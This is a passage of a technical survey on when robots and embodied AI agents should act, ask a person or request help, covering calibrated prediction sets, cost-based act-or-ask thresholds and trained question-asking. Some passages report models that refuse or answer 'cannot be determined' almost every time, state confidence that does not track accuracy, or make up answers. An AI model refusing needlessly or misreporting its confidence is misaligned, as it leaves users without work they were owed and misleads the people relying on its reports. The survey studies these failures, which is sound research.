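4. The vision-language model scores the options, and a calibrated threshold reduces them to a prediction set, as in KnowNo.

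If the set contains a single motion, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to take over and steer the arm. Recordings of these takeovers train a small network that corrects the policy's movements.

#### Scoring the person's possible intentions

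Suppose a person says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions put it in the right-hand hole. A direct query tends to favour that hole, because it is the only outcome on offer. UPS instead has the model list what the person might mean and estimate how likely each meaning is. It then scores the options under each meaning and combines the results:

p(option) = sum over intents of p(option | outcomes, intent) × p(intent | instruction)

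In an invented example, the model gives a 70% chance that the person is right-handed. If the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 0.95 and "none of the above" gets 0.05. If the person is left-handed, the two scores swap. Overall, the right-hand hole scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and "none of the above" scores 0.32. Both are above the threshold of 0.25, so both stay in the set and the robot asks which hand the person uses. If the answer is "left", "none of the above" rises to 0.95 and is the only option that stays in the set, which shows that the robot can't do what the person wants.

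Telling the model to reason step by step didn't work as well. In UPS's tests, the model then treated almost everything as ambiguous, which often led the robot to ask a question in nearly every case. *Introspective Planning* found a smaller effect. Step-by-step reasoning without retrieved examples raised the share of clear instructions that led to a question from 3.8% to 10.3%.

UPS also counts a set as correct only if it contains every option that fits the instruction, whereas KnowNo needs only one acceptable option. To do this, UPS calibrates on the correct option with the lowest probability. This makes lucky guesses less likely, but it lowers the threshold and can let in more wrong options.

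#### Results with a robot arm

The tests of UPS covered three tasks. A real arm put a cup into one of two bins or a table leg into one of two holes, and a simulated arm placed a nut on a peg. UPS's scores reached the 85% coverage target on all three tasks and balanced coverage against questions better than the other scoring methods did. The next table compares UPS and Forewarn, which steers the same policy without calibration, on the cup task. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

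| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions | Ran a wrong motion, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| UPS | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| UPS after training on takeovers | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Wrong motions fell from eight trials to two, which matters more than the rise in success. In five other trials, UPS correctly asked for help with something the robot couldn't do. After training on the takeovers, the robot succeeded more often and no longer needed that help, but wrong motions rose to four trials.

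People also intervened less with UPS. On the cup task, a person was needed in an average of 6% of time steps with UPS, 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. With UPS, a question counts as a single time step, which favours a method that asks questions. On the table-leg task, the average was 5% with UPS, barely below the 6% with a person watching.

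The guarantee doesn't fully cover the choice among the three responses. It covers whether the set contains the correct options, but the set may also contain wrong ones. If the robot can't do a task and the set holds "none of the above" plus one wrong outcome, the robot asks a question when it needs a demonstration. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate. If the world model shows the cup landing in the bin when the gripper would drop it, the robot can carry out a motion that fails. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* attributes weaker results on the leg and nut tasks to the world model's difficulty with precise contact.

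### Calibrating on complete runs

Reliable confidence at each step isn't enough to predict how often whole tasks will succeed, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that covers agents with and without bodies. Suppose a task has two steps and each goes right in 90% of runs. The whole task succeeds in 90% of runs if both errors happen in the same runs, but in only 80% if they happen in different ones.

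Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the problem by calibrating on the outcome of complete runs. Their system, R2-VLA, gives a VLA four frames from expert demonstrations that resemble the current scene. A small added network estimates how far the VLA's next motion is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help and the expert supplies the motion. The threshold comes from a statistical test:

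1. The program picks ten candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, the robot attempts 200 complete tasks, with the expert helping whenever the robot asks. The program counts the failures, F.
3. The program calculates the chance of seeing F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε, the highest rate the user accepts. This is P(B ≤ F), where B follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and failure probability ε.
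4. A threshold passes if that chance is at most 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by ten allows for the ten chances to pass by luck.
5. Among the thresholds that pass, the program uses the one with the fewest requests for help.

The chosen threshold keeps the failure rate at or below ε with at least 95% confidence. For a target success rate of 80%, ε is 20%, so a robot exactly at the limit would fail about 40 of the 200 tasks. A threshold passes only if the robot fails at most 25, a success rate of at least 87.5%. Each candidate threshold needs its own runs because the expert's help changes what the robot sees next. This also means that a lower threshold doesn't always lead to more requests.

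Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated arm and four groups of tasks.

| VLA | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of VLA and task group, and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. The timing of questions also mattered. With equally frequent but randomly timed questions, π0-FAST had a success rate of 65.5%.

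The help rates are high relative to the success rates. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST requested help at 66.3% of steps and still succeeded only 42.7% of the time. The expert in these experiments was another trained network, which could answer as often as necessary, but a person who had to supply the motion at half of all decision points would be operating the arm almost full-time.

In the three π0-FAST task groups with an 80% target, success in the final evaluation was between 78.9% and 83.2%, although a threshold needs at least 87.5% success in the calibration runs to pass. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in all three groups, so the evaluation scenes were probably harder than the calibration scenes.

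More calibration runs reduce the number of questions, because the test then needs a smaller margin. With 50 runs per threshold, the test allows at most two failures for an 80% target. Increasing the runs from 50 to 400 cut π0-FAST's average help rate from 55.1% to 45.9%, with almost no change in success.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it promises at the chosen rate | Main data in the experiments |
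|---|---|---|
| *Introspective Planning* | The set contains the option the person wants | 400 tasks with explanations, 400 for calibration |
| *CoFineLLM* | Every correct step of a plan is in its set | 4,000 solved tasks for training, 400 for calibration |
| HERACLEs | The plan completes the mission, if skills never fail | Sample missions with correct plans, and a formula for each mission |
| UPS | The set contains every correct option at each check | 80 labelled instructions, plus robot data for the policy and world model |
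| R2-VLA | Complete runs succeed, with 95% confidence in the calibration | 200 runs for each of ten thresholds |

Only R2-VLA's guarantee accounts for failed movements. It also accounts for the helper's mistakes, because a bad answer during calibration can cause a failure that counts in the test. The other methods' guarantees require the person to answer correctly. But R2-VLA's result applies only to helpers like the one in the calibration runs, and a less skilled person could raise the failure rate above the limit.

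Like KnowNo's, all five guarantees depend on new tasks resembling the calibration data, and the evidence on what happens when they don't is mixed. On 100 kitchen tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, *Introspective Planning* found that KnowNo still reached its 85% target with GPT-4 but only 80% with GPT-3.5. The paper's own method scored 92% with GPT-4 but was tested on these tasks only without calibration. *CoFineLLM* kept its old threshold in a new grid world with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Coverage was 98.1% against a target of 95%, and the agent asked at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the new grid had 15 cells rather than 36, so the tasks may have been easier.

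When a robot learns from its helpers, its behaviour changes, which makes the old threshold unreliable even if the surroundings stay the same. UPS therefore recalibrates after training on takeovers. R2-VLA adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations, and its success rate rises while its help rate falls. After each update it needs fresh calibration runs, and it divides the 5% risk of a bad threshold among all the rounds. With ten thresholds and 200 runs each, one round takes 2,000 runs. That is feasible in a simulator, but on a real robot a person would have to be available to help throughout.

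## Asking after a failure, and weighing a question against a mistake

KnowNo and the methods built on it start from an error rate that the user accepts. The second approach instead assigns penalties to mistakes and questions, and the robot asks when the expected penalty for asking is lower than the expected penalty for acting. This suits a robot that has just failed, because it must choose a repair, and the wrong one wastes time or makes things worse.

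### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information. It compares the best the robot can do after hearing the answer with the best it can do now:

value of a question = sum over answers of [p(answer) × value of the best action after it] − value of the best action now

The robot should ask if the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose a planner has a 90% chance of picking the right cup, and the penalty is 2 for asking and 1 for fetching the wrong cup. A reliable answer reduces the expected penalty for a mistake by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the robot should fetch the cup without asking. If the planner has the same 90% chance of choosing correctly between a plastic and a metal bowl for the microwave, but the penalty for a mistake is 100, the answer reduces the expected penalty by 10 and the robot should ask. A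 robot that asks only when its confidence falls below 85% would act without asking in both cases.

An answer that can't change the robot's action is worth nothing, however uncertain the robot was.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate these quantities. The model lists what the user might want with a probability for each, generates possible answers to a question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. In one test, a correct guess was worth 1 point when the agent was naming an animal and 10 when it was diagnosing a disease. Across this and two other tasks, with several different penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These agents worked only with text. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), also about agents without bodies, replaces the model's estimates with a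 solver that computes how much worse a plan could turn out if a given fact stayed unknown.

### The act-or-ask threshold

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the idea to a robot arm that has just failed. The robot has one prepared repair for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder if the grip was weak. It can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person one question. The unit of cost is one retry:

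- A correct repair costs 1.
- A wrong repair costs 10 more, or 11 in total, because the robot has to undo it and start over.
- A question costs 3, for the person's interrupted attention.

The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

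acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when 8.5p = 5, or p ≈ 0.59, where p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right. At 40% accuracy, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so the robot should act.

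If the penalty for asking a question is c instead of 3, the threshold becomes (8 − c)/8.5. It is 0.82 for a penalty of 1, 0.59 for 3 and 0.24 for 6. At 10 the threshold is negative, so the robot should never ask. Even with no penalty the threshold is only 0.94, because the person is sometimes wrong and the robot follows the answer without checking it.

The probability p describes how well the robot diagnoses failures, which may be much worse than its sensors allow. A robot that reads its camera images badly should ask about a failure even when the images clearly show the cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore measure p in advance, on 25 staged failures of each type. These staged failures, like KnowNo's calibration set, have to resemble what the robot will meet later.

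With simpler rules, an agent can decide when to ask for help after a failure without estimating probabilities or weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake. The AHCE system counts failures and asks for help when the count gets too high. In *Recova* (2026), a robot tries its own recovery behaviours first and requests a demonstration only if they all fail. Such rules are easy to set up, but they allow the same number of attempts whether a failed attempt wastes a few seconds or breaks a glass.

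### What cameras and force sensors reveal

To find out how well a robot could diagnose its failures, Pathak and Krishna caused them on purpose in LIBERO, the simulator used to test R2-VLA. They produced 2,200 failures of each of three types:

- In grasp failures, the object slips out because the grip is weak, the object is heavy or its surface is slippery.
- In detection failures, the robot can't find the object because something hides it, it isn't there, the light is dim, or the instruction uses a name outside the robot's vocabulary.
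- In placement failures, the container is closed, full or out of reach.

For each type, they trained small classifiers to identify the cause from one sensor's data. A classifier can score well by relying on a quirk of the simulation, so they retested each one with scrambled labels, unfamiliar table textures and new camera angles.

Images were enough to diagnose detection failures. The classifier identified the right cause 91% of the time, and 81% from new camera angles. For grasp failures, the best image classifier reached 55%, while one that used force measurements from the wrist and gripper reached 99%. The placement classifier scored nearly 100% from familiar angles and 61% from new ones. One cause of placement failure is that the container has moved, and the classifier had learned to detect this from where the container usually appears in the image.

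The contrast between cameras and force sensors comes partly from the simulator, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might show the arm sagging under a heavy object. Still, the 99% result shows that the robot's own sensor readings can contain an answer missing from its camera images.

### Comparing six models with the rule

Pathak and Krishna then gave the camera images to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Each model saw eight images from a failed attempt and picked a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

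On grasp failures, no model beat the 40% baseline of always naming the most common cause. On detection failures, with the "cannot be determined" option removed, the best model scored 42%, compared with 31% for always naming the most common cause and 91% for the small classifier.

Some models appeared cautious because they chose "cannot be determined" almost every time. For three of the models, the researchers moved that option from the end of the list to the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL had chosen it for every grasp failure and now chose it for 3–6% of them. In 33 of 35 cases it picked whichever option came second. Cosmos-Reason2's rate fell from 94% to 3% on detection failures, but it and a related model, Cosmos3-Nano, still chose the option for grasp failures wherever it appeared in the list. A robot that asked for help whenever its model chose "cannot be determined" could therefore ask all the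 time or almost never, depending on the order of the options. KnowNo shuffles its options, which spreads this kind of bias across them but doesn't remove it.

The models' stated confidence was no more useful. On grasp failures, Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time. Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined.

In the main test, the models could either name a cause and act or ask a question. The prompt stated all the costs. A simulated user answered with the 80/15/5 reliability described above, and its reply didn't depend on how the model worded the question. The next table shows the results on 35 grasp failures. The "best fixed rule" always makes the same choice, based on a diagnosis accuracy of about 32%. At that accuracy, asking is the better choice if the cost of a question is below about 5.3.

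| Model | Help rate by tasks, question cost 3 | Help rate by tasks, question cost 10 | Average cost, question cost 3 | Average cost, question cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 100% | 0% | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 86% | 86% | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 23% | 29% | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3 | 86% | 77% | 8.1 | 12.7 |
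| Pixtral | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 16.7 |

None of the models adjusted sensibly to the price. Three asked every time at both prices, and Llama 3.2 rarely asked at either. The prompt's wording had more effect than the price. When the prompt told Cosmos-Reason2 to ask only if its chance of being right was below the calculated threshold, it asked in 11% of cases, because it always reported a confidence of 100.

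Asking helped the models that used the answers well. Four of the six models reached a final accuracy between 70% and 81% after a question, close to the simulated user's 80%. Pixtral asked after every failure but did much worse. Its average cost of 9.1 corresponds to a wrong repair in 18 of 35 failures.

The simulated user also made the task easier by naming the cause in nearly the same words as the list. When Pathak and Krishna tried replies that only implied the cause, such as a remark that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%, and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. Accuracy fell much less for the other two models tested. For a model like Qwen2.5-VL, the 80% in the formula overstates the value of asking unless people use the robot's vocabulary.

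These models are small, and each test set had only 35 or 36 failures, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Pathak and Krishna recommend setting the threshold in the robot's program, using measured accuracy and stated penalties but not the model's confidence. One drawback is that a robot using a single average accuracy makes the same decision for every failure of a type, including those it would have diagnosed correctly.

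### Checking a sensor before asking a person

Force data show why a grasp failed, so a robot can check them before it interrupts anyone. Pathak and Krishna summarized the readings in ten lines of text, including peak force and when the object began to slip, and gave the models this summary instead of the images. Four of the six models then beat the 40% baseline, scoring between 46% and 54%. On 35 failures, that is two to five more correct answers than the baseline, and still far below the classifier's 99%.

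Qwen2.5-VL improved only when it had the text and the images together, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 51%. If reading the sensor costs 0.5 and the robot must then act, the expected cost is

0.5 + 11 − 10 × 0.51 = 6.4

Acting on the images alone carries a penalty of about 7.8. Asking a person carries a total penalty of 5.5 when the penalty for a question is 3, and 8.5 when it is 6. The robot should ask a person when the question penalty is 3 and read its sensor when it is 6. The same switch is worthwhile for four of the six models. The exceptions are Llama 3.2, which did well with the text alone but fell back to 31% when it had both text and images, and Cosmos-Reason2, which gained nothing from the text.

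### Learning when help is likely to work

The threshold is based on the assumption that the person is equally helpful in every situation. Jiang and colleagues drop that assumption. Their robot, which isn't a language-model agent, explores tunnels and similar terrain while a remote operator supervises. The operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. A small neural network uses the robot's recent speed, progress and surroundings to determine at each moment whether to send an alert.

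The researchers trained the network on 134 simulated missions, which they cut into more than 99,000 overlapping segments and supplemented with simulated interventions. The network estimates the long-run reward of sending an alert and of carrying on. It also learns to predict, as scores between 0 and 1, how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

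An alert earns a large reward if the operator steps in and the robot then covers new ground. It earns a penalty if the operator steps in but the robot covers no new ground, or if nobody responds and the robot gets unstuck by itself. If nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, the alert earns a small reward, because it was justified.

Jiang and colleagues compared the network with three other policies. The threshold policy sends an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or has covered no new ground in 10 seconds. The score policy uses the two predictions directly, and sends an alert when the robot's expected progress is below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with it. LinUCB, a standard learning method, bases each alert decision only on the immediate reward. The simulation used 100 runs, half with waypoints modelled on expert operators and half with waypoints modelled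 on novices.

| Policy | Area explored, expert help | Area explored, novice help | Recovery time, expert help | Recovery time, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 m² | 190 m² | 71 s | 101 s |
| Score | 219 m² | 205 m² | 44 s | 64 s |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 206 m² | 39 s | 57 s |
| Learned network | 232 m² | 217 m² | 29 s | 41 s |

The score policy and LinUCB achieved most of the gain in area over the threshold policy. The network increased area over LinUCB by 3% with expert help and 5% with novice help, and shortened recovery by about a quarter in both cases.

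Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the person helped, since the robot might have freed itself. To check, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with the intervention.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions. While watching it, they also had to check the labels it gave to objects it found.

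| Measure | No alerts | Threshold | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never sent an alert, because people had to keep checking on it. Several participants said the alerts were most useful while they were busy with the labels. So how much a question burdens someone depends on what they would otherwise be doing. A robot that asks reliably can save its supervisor effort, but Pathak and Krishna's formula gives every question a fixed penalty of 3.

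Trust and the perceived usefulness of alerts didn't differ significantly between the sessions. The real-robot study also left out the score policy and LinUCB, so it shows that learned alerts beat a rule based on elapsed time, but not that this particular network is necessary.

### Weighing questions against movement

A robot looking for an object can often answer its own question by going to look, which takes time and energy. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ESearch-R1*, trained a vision-language model to choose between looking, asking and checking its memory. Instructions such as "find the cup" fit two to five objects in a simulated home, and only one of them is the right one. Each action has a price:

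- Moving costs 1.0 per unit of distance.
- The first question costs 0.5, and each further question costs 0.1 more than the one before.
- Looking up something the robot has already seen costs 0.01.

The simulated user also becomes less helpful with every question, as a tired person might. The model first learned from 800 solved examples with written reasons. It then made several attempts at each task, and training made attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely. Each score was the reward for success minus the total penalty.

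| Version | Success | Average cost of successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.5% | 1.6 |
| Without the second training stage | 59.2% | 2.3 |
| Without memory | 52.0% | 2.3 |
| Without questions | 10.5% | 1.0 |
| Larger model without this training | 60.0% | 3.3 |

The second stage hardly changed the success rate but cut the cost by about 30%, mainly because the robot checked its memory more and moved less. Without questions, the robot nearly always failed. The low cost reported for that condition is misleading because it covers only the few searches that succeeded.

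The penalties also make an immediate wrong answer score better than a typical successful search. Success earns 1.0, so a successful search with the average penalty of 1.6 scores −0.6, while an immediate wrong answer scores −0.1. Training also penalised the model for straying far from its behaviour at the end of the first stage, which probably kept it searching.

#### Pricing questions by how much they give away

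Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, penalize each question according to how much information its answer provides. Their agent must find one particular object among similar ones in a simulated building, and it can ask four kinds of question. The penalty is 0.103 for asking whether a visible object is the target, 0.162 for asking which room to search, 0.182 for asking what the object looks like, and 0.240 for asking the route. To derive these figures, Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate how much each kind of clue in existing collections of navigation instructions and dialogues reduces uncertainty.

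A successful search scores e^(−total penalty), which is 1 if the agent asks no questions, and a failed search scores zero. An agent that succeeds after asking one question each about the room, the route and the target scores e^(−0.505), or about 0.60.

These penalties measure how much of the task the agent left to someone else. A person may find it as easy to point out the route as to confirm the target, but the route question carries more than twice the penalty. A designer who wants to reduce people's effort would need different penalties.

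In 500 test searches, the researchers' own agent got within 1.5 metres of the target 35.3% of the time and asked 3.6 questions per search. Without questions, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, even though it received a full description of the target at the start. Other agents asked too many questions when there was no penalty for asking. GTA, for example, succeeded in 26.7% of searches and asked 8.3 questions per search. When its prompt stated the penalties and a limit on questions, it succeeded in 26.0% and asked 3.4.

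The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the cap on the number of questions, and the cap would reduce asking even if the model ignored the penalties. So the result may be no more encouraging than Pathak and Krishna's finding that models ignore the penalty for asking a question.

#### Messages between partners

When a person and an agent share a task, each may have seen things the other hasn't. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator), which weighs sending a message against every other action the agent could take.

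1. A language model reasons about what to do next. Its reasoning usually contains unstated guesses, for instance that the cupcakes are in the living room.
2. A second call to the model arranges these guesses in a tree with up to three levels. Each branch assumes that a guess is true or false and ends in an action. If the cupcakes are in the living room, the agent should go there. If they aren't, its partner may know where they are, so it should send a message.
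3. A third call estimates how likely each branch is and how much its action would help, both from 0 to 1. The program then computes

score = likelihood × gain − cost

The cost of a movement depends on its distance, and the cost of a message depends on its length. The agent takes the action with the highest score. If exploring the living room has a likelihood of 0.4, a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, it scores 0.02. A message with a likelihood of 0.6, a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.20, so the agent sends it.

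The numbers depend on how accurate the model's estimates are. Four experts rated the same branches on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model's ratings differed from theirs by 0.9 to 1.1 points on average. Seo and colleagues call this strong agreement, but if the experts' ratings were evenly spread, answering 3 every time would be off by an average of only 1.2 points.

Even so, the method worked well in simulated households where two agents gathered objects together. With GPT-4o mini, PCE finished in 42.8 steps on average and sent 1.7 messages. The best competing method took 46.8 steps and sent 6.0 messages. A version of PCE that never sent messages took 45.4 steps, and one that tried to settle everything by message before moving took 46.7.

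Twelve people then worked with three versions of the agent. They finished in 72 steps with PCE, 76 with a silent agent, and 114 with one that sent a message before every physical action. Participants trusted the silent agent significantly less than PCE because they couldn't tell what it was doing. They rated the talkative agent as less useful and less efficient than PCE, and complained that it kept interrupting their work. PCE's score penalizes longer messages but has no term for the trust that a message can build.

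## Choosing what to ask

The form of a robot's question limits how many possibilities one answer can rule out and affects how much work the person must do to reply.

### How much an answer can settle

Suppose a person asks for "the cup" and the robot has found four. A red cup and a white cup are on the counter, and a red cup and a green cup are on the table. If all four are equally likely, asking "Is it red?" leaves two cups whatever the answer is. Asking "Is it on the counter?" then leaves one, so these two questions always identify the cup. "Is it the green cup?" is a worse first question because it identifies the cup only one time in four and otherwise leaves three.

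Information theory measures the difference in bits. If the chance of a "yes" is q, a yes-or-no question yields on average

information = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The answer to "Is it red?" is yes with probability q = 1/2, so the question yields 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can provide. "Is it the green cup?" has q = 1/4 and yields 0.81 bits on average. Identifying one of four equally likely cups takes 2 bits, or two questions that each halve the options. Asking about the cups one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average and three at most, only slightly more than halving. With 16 cups, halving takes four questions, while asking about them one at a time takes more than eight on average.

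Halving the number of cups is the best plan only when the person is equally likely to want each one. If the person wants the green cup 70% of the time and each of the other three 10%, "Is it the green cup?" yields 0.88 bits of information and "Is it red?" yields 0.72. Asking about the green cup first then takes 1.5 questions on average, instead of the two that halving takes.

A multiple-choice question can settle more in one reply. If the robot lists all four cups, as KnowNo does with its options, one answer provides the full 2 bits, but the person has to read or listen to every option. An open question, such as "Which cup would you like?", is quick to ask. The person might reply "the white one", which settles it, or "the red one", which leaves two possible cups. They might also ask for a glass, which a list of cups would not have included. But the person has to work out what the robot needs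 to know, and the robot has to interpret the reply.

These calculations assume that the person knows the answer. According to *Asking What Matters*, which studies software agents with simulated users, an effective question asks for information that affects whether the task succeeds and that the user can realistically supply. "Is it on the counter?" splits the four cups evenly but doesn't help the robot if the person has forgotten where they left the cup.

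Some questions are requests for action. When something blocks the view of an object, a person would normally ask someone to move the obstruction. ProactiveBench, a benchmark described in The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, tests whether AI models do the same. Almost none of the 22 models asked for what they needed. Instead, they made up an answer or refused to give one. Simple reinforcement learning showed some promise as a remedy.

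### Training an agent to ask

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to ask and what to ask. Its task, ASK-TO-ACT, is set in simulated apartments in Habitat. A person with a particular cup in mind says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The robot, a simulated Spot, starts at a random place and sees only what its camera shows, so it has to explore before it knows how many cups there are. If it asks too early, it may waste a question on a distinction that doesn't matter.

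The cups may differ in colour, location, size or a combination of these. The robot can ask three kinds of question, each built from a template:

- "Is it the red cup?" (appearance)
- "Is the object on the kitchen counter?" (location)
- "Is it the large cup?" (size)

A simulated user answered the robot's questions with yes or no. Before training, a language model received a text description of the whole scene and of the object the user wanted. It listed the steps of the task and every shortest sequence of questions that would identify the object. The program used these lists to choose the answers and to reward the robot, so a second language model did not have to run throughout training. This worked only because templates limited what the robot could ask.

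#### The model and its rewards

The trained model is a half-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. It receives the instruction, its past images and actions, and the answers so far, and writes either a question or the name of one of 116 skills. Ramrakhya and colleagues call it a vision-language-action model (VLA), but it works as a planner because it chooses skills by name and the simulator carries them out.

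Questions contain more tokens than skill names, which creates the length bias that KnowNo avoids by scoring single letters. Ramrakhya and colleagues instead average over the m tokens of an action:

log p(action) = (1/m) × sum of log p(token)

At each step, the model receives this reward:

reward = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + r × useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

Each term applies only when its event occurs, except the last, which is a small penalty for every step. A subgoal is a necessary stage, such as picking up the right cup. The values of r add up to 1 over a task, so if three questions are necessary, each useful one earns 0.33. If four cups of different colours stand on the same table, asking about colour earns a reward, but asking whether the cup is on the table doesn't. The budget is normally K, the smallest number of questions that can identify the object.

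#### Results

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the agent in 63 apartments and tested it in 20 others. One group of tests used familiar kinds of ambiguity in new apartments. A second group also required more questions than any training task. For example, the agent had to tell apart three or four objects by appearance after practising with two.

On tasks with a single object to move, the agent succeeded in 89.8% of the first group and 65.2% of the second. A version that couldn't ask questions succeeded in 33.7% and 22.4%, no better than a perfect planner delivering a randomly chosen matching object (37.3% and 23.7%).

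A harder set of tests involved several objects and required the robot to open furniture. The table compares the trained agent with prompted versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and with supervised training. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the minimum needed for the first group of tests.

| Agent | What it receives | Success, new apartments | Success, new kinds of task | Questions ÷ minimum |
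|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text describing the whole home | 41.7% | 39.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Text describing the whole home | 46.7% | 44.4% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Text describing what it has seen so far | 35.5% | 32.2% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 15.7% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| Supervised training | Camera images | 33.6% | 29.5% | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Camera images | 45.9% | 38.7% | 0.9 |

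The small trained model, using only camera images, nearly matched a much larger one that had worked examples and a perfect description of the home. When GPT-4o had to explore, it asked almost four times as many questions as necessary, even with worked examples. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the gap between prompting and training may be smaller now.

The supervised model learned from about 40,000 successful runs by a scripted expert, which explored the whole apartment before asking anything. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that this model did worse because it asked too few questions. But in new apartments the two models asked almost equally often, so the number of questions can't explain much of the 12-point gap there. The supervised model may have asked at worse moments or made less use of the answers.

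#### Rewarding the questions themselves

Ramrakhya and colleagues also removed parts of the reward. The agent never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task. When it was also rewarded for subgoals, but not for useful questions, it succeeded in 22.4% of tests in new apartments and 16.5% of those on new kinds of task, and it asked fewer than half the questions it needed.

Subgoal rewards encourage questions indirectly, since an agent that knows which cup to fetch picks up the right one more often. But a lucky guess earns the same 2.5 points as an informed choice. To learn that asking helps, the agent has to ask a relevant question, interpret the answer and fetch the right object before it receives any reward for the question. A direct reward for useful questions requires fewer of these steps.

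Another experiment used separate models trained with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4 questions. Larger budgets raised the success rate, but the agents also asked more questions relative to the minimum. The penalty for exceeding the budget is mild. A success earns 10 points and each extra question loses 0.05, so a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of success offsets one extra question. Because each budget required its own training run, an owner who wanted the robot to ask fewer questions would need a different model.

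### Asking only about what changes the route

ASK-TO-ACT rewards questions that identify an object. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by their effect on the whole plan. Its system directs a drone in search-and-rescue exercises, where an operator might say "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person" without specifying where the medicine is.

The system identifies the destination first, because it determines which obstacles matter. A language model estimates how likely each detected object is to be the target. If several objects exceed a threshold, the system can compare their sizes or distances, or ask the operator. A search program then finds the best route under different assumptions about which uncertain obstacles the drone can pass. The system never asks about an obstacle that lies on none of these routes.

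In an invented example, the shortest route goes through a net, the next shortest goes through smoke, and a long detour avoids both. If the drone can pass the net, the smoke doesn't matter. Fang and colleagues charge 10 for each interruption (λ₁) and 1 for each obstacle the operator has to assess (λ₂). The program looks for the set of obstacles U that minimizes the expected total:

V(s) = minimum over U of [λ₁ + |U| × λ₂ + expected V after the answers]

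Here s is what the system knows so far, and V is zero once only one route is possible. If p is the chance that the drone can pass the net, the two sensible plans cost:

asking about both at once = 10 + 2 = 12

asking about the net, then the smoke if necessary = 11 + (1 − p) × 11

The drone should ask about both obstacles together at p = 0.5, where the second plan costs 16.5, and about the net alone at p = 0.95, where that plan costs 11.55. High interruption costs therefore favour bundling questions, even when one answer may turn out to be unnecessary.

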